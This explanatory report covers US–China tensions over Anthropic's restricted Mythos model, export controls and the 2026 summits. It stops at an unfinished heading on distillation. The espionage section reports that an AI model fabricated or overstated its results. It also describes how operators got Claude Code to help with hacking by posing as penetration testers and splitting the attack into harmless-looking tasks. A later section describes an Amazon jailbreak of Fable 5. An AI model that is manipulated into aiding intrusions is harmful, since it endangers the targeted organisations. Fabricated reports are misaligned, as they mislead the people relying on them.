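# Beijing's concern over Anthropic's Mythos before the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

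## What Mythos is and why China cannot use it

On August 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials in Beijing feared that Anthropic's Mythos, an American AI model, could be used as a cyber weapon against China. The officials also resented Anthropic's refusal to give China access even for ordinary use, according to The Next Web's account of the report in *China champions open AI to the world*. President Xi Jinping was due in the United States on September 24 to meet President Donald Trump, and Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere beforehand.

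Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes the Claude family of AI models, and Mythos is the line in that family that it restricts most tightly. Users in China face two separate barriers. Anthropic lets only organizations it has vetted use Mythos, whatever their country, because of what the model can do to other people's software. Under an older policy that covers every Claude model, it also refuses to sell to customers in China or to companies under Chinese control, even for harmless uses.

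### From a software flaw to an attack

Most programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider do things the program's makers never meant to allow. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and working code that takes advantage of it an exploit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explained in a review of Mythos that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit require different skills. After finding the weakness, an attacker must devise the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's instructions. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker knows, it can write a patch, which fixes the vulnerability on every machine where someone installs it.

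Mythos found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested the model for Anthropic, explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports back which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could therefore send a report with a starting number roughly two billion places off. At that distance the system's arithmetic failed, and it treated the number as both too low and too high. It then deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

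Anyone able to connect to the machine could do this as often as they liked, and the flaw had existed for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it, but the attack still works on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. Carlini and colleagues call a flaw that is publicly known but not yet widely patched an N-day.

Mythos is a closed model. It runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and customers send it requests over the internet, so Anthropic can choose its customers, monitor how they use the model and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download, run and modify. Many of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, so American companies can download them, but Chinese companies cannot do the same with Claude.

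### The release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, together with a program for using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In one example, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In another, it combined several flaws in the core of Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

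Carlini and colleagues used a simple method to find these bugs. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to look for a security vulnerability. To spread the search, they had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned separate copies to different files, starting with the highest-ranked. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the crash described above. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

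In April, outsiders could check only a small part of this. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and Anthropic withheld the details to keep them from attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the undisclosed finds, which would let it prove later that it had them at the time. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That is decent evidence about the 198, but the contractors were working for Anthropic, and the count of thousands was partly extrapolated from their results. The general point also had support from outside the company. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers at the British government's AI Security Institute judged the model a step up from earlier ones.

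Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), the long technical document that accompanied the announcement, that it withheld the model "largely due to" its cybersecurity skills, which can help attackers as well as defenders. The company worried more about the model's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in May that the ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

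Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for judging when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, did not require it to hold Mythos Preview back. It did so because it expected other developers to reach the same level before long (by June it was estimating six to twelve months) and wanted the owners of important software to find and fix its flaws first.

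Project Glasswing was the means of giving them that head start. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch:

- the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA
- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software

Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work, such as scanning their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a fragment of a word). It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and pledged to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

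In early June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company did not name them. A person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a list of countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats from TechCrunch. The list includes Australia, Canada, much of western Europe, India, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

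### A general model under a special restriction

Anthropic has consistently described Mythos as a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company did not explicitly train it to hack and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. The system card also reports large gains in office work and research assistance. News coverage has sometimes described the model more narrowly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) introduced it as a model "aimed at finding cybersecurity vulnerabilities", which is misleading as a description of the model, though it fairly describes what Glasswing partners may use it for. The difference matters to Beijing's second complaint because a purpose-built hacking tool would have no ordinary uses to withhold.

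Nobody had Mythos for ordinary use until June 9, when Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with the safeguards in place. Separate AI systems screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs), and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5. A US government order interrupted access to both models later that month.

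By early October, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, opened a three-tier scheme through which security teams can apply for access, and moved the Glasswing members into it. The next version, Mythos 5.2, shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 and is open to vetted security and life-science organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

From June, the complaint about ordinary use applied to a specific product. Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public. It wrote at the launch that the model was available "everywhere", meaning everywhere Anthropic does business.

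### How Anthropic shut China out

Anthropic's regional rule was the first barrier to Chinese use of Mythos, and it is a term of contract. Anthropic requires its customers to comply with a policy on the countries and regions it supports, and China is not among them. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that companies in Russia, North Korea and Iran were also excluded by September 2025. OpenAI did not offer its products in China either. Anthropic wrote its rule itself, citing legal, regulatory and security risks, although The Next Web makes it sound like a statute by calling Mythos a system that China "cannot legally touch".

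When the ban depended only on location, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic closed that gap on September 4, 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extends the ban to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the groups that stood to lose access, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder.

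Anthropic and OpenAI were already staying out of the Chinese market, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstates the change when it calls this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The new element was the ownership test, which also applies to Chinese companies abroad.

Anthropic's main reason was legal compulsion. It argued that authoritarian states can order companies they control to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies cannot easily refuse, whatever their employees want. Applications these companies built with Claude could therefore end up serving the Chinese military or intelligence agencies. Anthropic also feared that distillation would help Chinese developers catch up and compete with American and allied technology companies. In the same post, it called for strong export controls to keep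 authoritarian countries from developing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been publicly arguing for technological sanctions on China.

This is more or less an answer to the question that Beijing's officials would reportedly raise eleven months later. Anthropic reasoned that even ordinary use by a Chinese-controlled company is a risk, because Chinese law allows the state to make demands of the company afterwards. Anthropic cited no case in which the state had made such a demand of a Claude customer, and a rule this broad covers a great many businesses that no intelligence service will ever care about. The distillation argument is partly commercial, since preventing distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as American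 security, but the rule also meant turning away paying customers.

### The espionage report of November 2025

Ten weeks after the ownership rule, Anthropic in effect accused the Chinese state of using Claude for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected in mid-September, by a group that the company labeled GTG-1002 and identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

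The operators worked through Claude Code, a version of Claude that carries out programming tasks by itself. They told it they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defenses. They split the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked innocent on its own. Several copies of Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Nearly all the tools were standard open-source ones.

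Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans picked the targets and approved break-ins, the use of stolen credentials in more sensitive systems, and the removal of data from the network. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the humans spent two to ten minutes. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check everything.

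There were doubts at the time about both the operation's autonomy and its attribution to Chinese hackers. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covered specialists who questioned how much of the operation had run by itself. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, agreed that the balance was shifting toward automation but said that people still anchored key elements, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The article also noted that Anthropic had not named the targets or explained how it had identified the hackers, though the company said it had "high confidence" in the identification. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, reported only a "likely China nexus".

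A Bloomberg reporter asked about the accusation the next day, at a briefing that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*. Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called the accusation groundless and unsupported by evidence, and added that China opposes hacking and fights it under its laws. The Star wrote in its headline that China refuted the claim, which is too strong because Lin offered nothing to disprove it. He was right that evidence was lacking, as far as the public record went, because Anthropic had published a detailed account of what the attackers did but almost nothing that would let a reader verify who they were.

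GTG-1002 used Claude Code about seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic detected the espionage operation after it had tightened the ownership rule, so the operation cannot have been the reason for that rule. If the attribution is correct, the exclusion of China had failed to keep out the users Anthropic was most concerned about. Anthropic did not explain how they had obtained their accounts.

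Anthropic repeated the accusation when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, naming China, along with Iran, North Korea and Russia, as a source of state-sponsored attacks on infrastructure. It argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also disclosed that it had been discussing the offensive and defensive capabilities of its new model, Mythos Preview, with US officials.

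## April and May 2026: a refused request and the first summit

At a private meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which the company announced that month. Anthropic refused. The New York Times first reported the exchange in May, just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, when their governments were already preparing to talk about AI.

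### The request in Singapore

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted the closed-door Singapore meeting. The Chinese representative cornered Anthropic's officials there and pushed for access, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, a short summary of the Times report. News of the exchange alarmed officials at the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defense policy. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

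The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning talks among researchers, company staff and former officials. Participants can't commit their governments to anything, but they usually report back to them, and formal talks often follow. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes several such exchanges on AI, which its writer took part in and which continued while the official channel was more or less frozen. The American participants wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, such as models that learn to deceive people or escape human control. The Chinese participants were more concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, and some asked why a country without a federal AI law should be leading the conversation. Some of the Americans proposed cooperating on safety tests and standards and stressed that neither country would need to share its core models,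 so a request for Mythos itself went far beyond what they had proposed.

The request matters more if the US officials were right that Beijing was behind it. In that case, the Chinese government used an unofficial channel to ask for the most tightly held AI model in the United States. Otherwise, a researcher asked on their own initiative at a conference and received the same refusal as every Chinese customer. The officials, who were unnamed, were giving their judgment, and no evidence for it has been published. It is plausible because many of the Chinese institutes that attend such meetings belong to the state, but the state could have allowed a researcher to attend without telling them to ask for Mythos.

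No Chinese version of the exchange seems to have appeared, and nobody raised it when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs took questions on May 12. Carnegie doesn't appear to have published an account either, although two of its China specialists wrote about AI talks between the two countries. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) discussed Mythos in May, on the eve of the summit, but didn't mention the Singapore meeting. Matt Sheehan's July article on the planned dialogue didn't mention it either.

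It is also unclear what the Chinese side wanted the model for. Telecomlive gives no reason for the request and names neither the think tank nor its representative. The most innocent possibility is that China wanted the chance that Project Glasswing's members had to find flaws in their own software before somebody else did. Even then, US officials had reason to worry. *AI vulnerability scanning*, an article on the trade site it-daily, explains that Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly, so the findings of the country's best security researchers reach its intelligence services. A Chinese organization that used Mythos to check Linux would presumably have had to give the state a list of flaws that also affected Linux users outside China.

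### First reactions in China

The first public reactions came mostly from the technology press and security specialists. *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated commentary published by ChinaTalk, an American newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found them surprisingly warm. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI" because of Dario Amodei's views, but Chinese programmers like Claude Code and use it despite the ban. Few commentators openly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model, and a writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold it back.

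Founder Park, GeekPark's sister publication for start-up founders, was more suspicious. Its writer joked that Amodei was running a protection racket in which Anthropic announces that AI can now break into anything, warns that evil nations will have the same ability within a year, and then sells safety to companies that share its values. More seriously, the writer argued that lagging developers had been able to study and distill the best American models because anyone could buy access. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, the laggards would struggle even to find out how those models behaved, so the writer called it an illusion that other companies, "especially Chinese ones", would soon catch up.

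Security specialists had more immediate worries. One pseudonymous researcher joked to the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical report was true, half the profession should jump into a river. The researcher added that nobody was about to empty people's Alipay accounts, but that an amateur might soon be able to carry out a serious attack with a few spoken instructions, when it had once taken an expert months. The researcher therefore thought Anthropic was right to let large companies check their systems first.

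None of those companies was Chinese, which was the main complaint of analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC. They argued that Glasswing's members would improve their defenses quickly with the model's help, while Chinese security firms had to manage without it. They also pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Western companies would learn of those flaws and fix them, but Chinese companies would have to find them on their own.

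The analysts were only partly right about open-source software. Once a Glasswing member has fixed a flaw in Linux, anyone can install the patch, so a hospital in Chengdu benefits as much as one in Chicago. But China is at a disadvantage in the weeks or months before the patch comes out, when members know about the flaw and outsiders don't. The disadvantage is greater for programs that Chinese companies write for the Chinese market, which Glasswing members have little reason to check.

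Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, was promoting its own AI for finding vulnerabilities, but the analyst Eugenio Benincasa doubted that it could reason as Anthropic says Mythos does. In *AI vulnerability scanning* he compares it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up individual stages of the work but doesn't do the whole job unaided.

Around April 28, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese security experts were starting to warn about AI-powered attacks. The report survives as a summary, The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026). Chinese networks rely heavily on surveillance and on cutting important systems off from the internet, and the report raised the possibility that these defenses would miss an attack run by a model.

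Commentators at state institutions focused on power and exclusion. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, described the organizations with access to the model as an "exclusive AI club". They included Amazon, Apple, Google and the American and British governments. Li accepted that such models could break into financial, energy, telecommunications and defense networks, but was more concerned that China might be shut out of advanced models, computing power and technical standards all at once. Li's proposed remedy was for China to build its own.

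On May 14, the day Trump and Xi held their talks, Anthropic published a policy paper urging the US government to do more to slow China's AI development. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and largely writes the world's rules for AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to China's science ministry, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic should have been arguing for dialogue.

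Chinese officials' private views are harder to establish. The best evidence from May comes from Sheehan, in the ChinaTalk conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He had been asking people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some had met officials who played Mythos down as one more cyber tool in a field where China had long experience, while others had met officials who seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk about it. Sheehan did not say which group was larger or more senior, and he added that nobody yet knew how the Communist Party leadership had taken the news.

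Sheehan's account is second-hand, but it fits what he knew from before Mythos. In September 2025, Chinese technical bodies gave more space to AI misuse and loss of human control in an official framework for managing AI risks. When Sheehan asked people involved what this meant, they told him the subject was on the agenda but they had not made up their minds about it. Mythos arrived seven months later, and it would be odd if a bureaucracy that was still undecided had agreed on how to respond.

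### How AI got onto the summit agenda

The two governments had met officially on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China, according to Singer, sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. When Trump returned to office in 2025, his officials showed no interest in another meeting. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk that Vice President JD Vance and others had openly mocked the idea of AI safety.

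Gewirtz thought Mythos had changed their minds. Anthropic had briefed the administration on what the model could do, and officials had to deal with an existing danger. On April 24, a Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, including ways to coordinate against threats from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the two governments were considering regular talks, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. When a Reuters reporter asked on May 7 who would lead for China, its Foreign Ministry said it had "no information to offer". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described even this reply as a hint that diplomats on both sides were working on the talks.

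The Americans had clear reason to want talks. Amodei had told CNBC that Chinese developers might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a US government testing center had put DeepSeek V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Geopolitechs argued that if the United States reviewed its most powerful models before release, its own developers would slow down, and Washington would want China's to slow down too. It added that keeping such models from criminals would achieve little once they could get an equivalent from China.

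The Chinese reservations that Geopolitechs collected were just as practical. Some experts feared that joint safety tests would let American intelligence look inside Chinese companies. Some thought an arrangement between only the two powers would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations. Many doubted that any American promise would survive Congress or the next election.

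Sheehan had the impression that the United States was pushing the topic and China was not, though he said he had no inside information. If he was right, the shaken officials he had heard about were not yet setting Chinese policy, or were not telling the Americans they were worried.

### The Beijing summit

Trump was in Beijing from May 13 to 15. On the second day, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models from non-state actors. His concern was partly domestic. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities and planned to move on to smaller ones. Bessent expected similar leaps in ability from Google's and OpenAI's models.

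In the same interview he said he thought Beijing was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and he did not believe there would be any discussions if China were leading. He said American best practices and values would go into the guardrails, and the United States would then "roll those out to the world."

Nobody can test what would have happened if China had been ahead. But an American lead can't be the whole explanation, because the United States was also ahead in 2024, when Chinese officials came to Geneva with little interest in frontier risks. By 2026, the Trump administration had begun to want the talks, and China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Singer pointed to the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that had started running its own tests for such risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described its results as similar to his company's.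 Bessent's version was also bound to irritate the Chinese experts in Geopolitechs' account, who already suspected that American proposals for guardrails were a way of holding China back.

Non-state actors were a natural common enemy for the Americans, but less obviously so for the Chinese. On ChinaTalk, Sheehan offered what he called a half-baked theory that American discussions of AI danger turn quickly to foreign terrorists, while Chinese officials worry less about them. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, thought he was wrong, because the Communist Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst and sees enemies everywhere. Sheehan agreed about the paranoia but said it was usually directed at the United States. If he was right, a protocol against criminals and terrorists would not address what Chinese officials feared most about a model like Mythos.

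China did not immediately confirm that Trump and Xi had reached any agreement on AI. When a Japanese reporter asked what they had agreed as Trump's visit ended on May 15, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied only that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". Four days later, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, he told the state broadcaster CCTV that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments.

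Guo's statement confirmed only part of what Bessent had said, although The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) treated it as confirmation. Guo announced a dialogue but gave no date, and he did not mention a protocol, non-state actors or Mythos. He spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, and China's complaints about chips fall under development.

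The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention AI, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted soon afterwards that the US government had issued nothing to match China's announcement. In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi judged from Trump's remarks on the flight home that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip export controls, even though the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had joined the trip at the last minute.

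American specialists saw it as a good sign that the talks left out chips. Singer had argued that the United States should refuse any deal that traded chips for Chinese promises on safety, and that the two sides should begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Two months later, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also opposed bargaining over chips and set a modest goal for the new dialogue. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and would use the talks to judge whether the other understood the dangers. Experienced negotiators can often judge this without trusting the other side's promises. On that view, the dialogue could be useful without producing an agreement. But the dialogue offered Chinese officials no way to get access to Mythos and no assurance about how the United States might use the model.

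### Trump's answer on cyberattacks

On the plane home, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cybersecurity with Xi. He said he had. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he added that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks in China, and said, "what they do, we do too."

Williams and Badgi took this to mean that Xi had turned the conversation from Chinese hacking to American operations against China. They called Trump's answer a notable concession from a sitting president, since US intelligence agencies regularly describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the country. In a campaign that US officials call Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy, water and communications networks, apparently to prepare for a future conflict. A separate operation, Salt Typhoon, may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. In December 2025 the administration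 had put off sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade deal.

The CSIS reading is reasonable, but it rests on a couple of sentences from Trump, who was recalling a private conversation. Trump said that Xi brought up American attacks, but he did not say which attacks Xi meant. That Xi did so to change the subject is an inference. Nothing in Trump's answer suggests that either man mentioned Mythos. American agencies had been accused of hacking Chinese targets long before the model existed, so Xi could have made the complaint without it.

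## June and July 2026: the licence order and the dispute over Chinese models

On June 12, 2026, four weeks after Trump left Beijing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. The order took Mythos offline for everyone, but Anthropic had both models running again by July 1. Later in July, the White House accused a Chinese company of copying Fable 5 and threatened sanctions, and Beijing threatened to respond.

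### The order of June 12

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for all customers, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026).

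Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also applied to foreigners in Anthropic's own offices.

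China was therefore part of the order's legal basis, although the order applied to foreigners regardless of their nationality or the risk they posed. The law firm Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The order changed little for users in China, because Anthropic already refused to serve them, though for 18 days that refusal was also US government policy.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Fable 5's users never see the model's parameters, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such access under export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipated the argument that access amounts to handing over the model because it makes distillation possible. It found the argument unconvincing because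 the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct something like the source code from them. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

### The Amazon report and the settlement

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix what was wrong with it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Dario Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem.

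Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in two weeks of testing, every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. If so, a Chinese attacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, but it had some outside support. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, about 100 security professionals wrote in an open letter that Mythos-class models were good at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift the controls.

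Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required.

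Lutnick relented in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 approved US institutions, including their foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day, but it was still working with the government to bring back the rest of Project Glasswing's members, including the foreign ones.

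In return Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of interrupting more innocent programming work. It also made several promises to the US government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports ahead of publication
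- staff and computing power for joint security research
- help in drawing up a voluntary standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented all this as safety work, and most of it is. But the settlement gave American agencies the next model before anyone else, which would have done little to reassure a Chinese official who already suspected that Mythos was a tool of the American state.

### The suspicion that China had reached Mythos

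The day after the order, Semafor published *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to the article, it was unclear which organization this was, how it had gained access and how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

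Fortune (2026) soon attributed to Semafor a suspicion that the Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article doesn't connect the group with the jailbreak. This matters because Amazon's jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and didn't provide access to Mythos.

On June 15 the Washington Post, citing two unnamed White House officials, offered a less dramatic explanation. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organizations it planned to admit to Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. While checking the additional names, officials found a South Korean telecommunications company that they believed had ties to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. The administration had been considering export controls for several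 weeks when Amazon's report arrived. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* added that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, so its story playing down Amazon's part should be read with some caution.

Wired then identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Shortly after Glasswing expanded in early June, the White House had asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so at once. Tom's Hardware noted that SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Yet the chipmaker SK hynix, another SK Group company, had received Mythos in the same expansion, and the reports mention no demand to end its access. SK Telecom said the allegations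 lacked "verified facts" and that it had no ties to China. Its denial of any ties goes too far, since it still listed an investment of about $17 million in a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom.

By June 26 Semafor was describing its scoop more cautiously, as US concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners "too closely linked to China", apparently meaning the Korean carrier SK Telecom. The "China-linked group" was probably a Korean customer that Anthropic had knowingly admitted, which is much less serious than a Chinese group getting into the model. This would also explain Anthropic's narrow denial, because the White House could have raised SK Telecom earlier without mentioning it in the argument about the jailbreak. No evidence has appeared that anyone in China used Mythos, through SK Telecom or otherwise.

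### How distillation works

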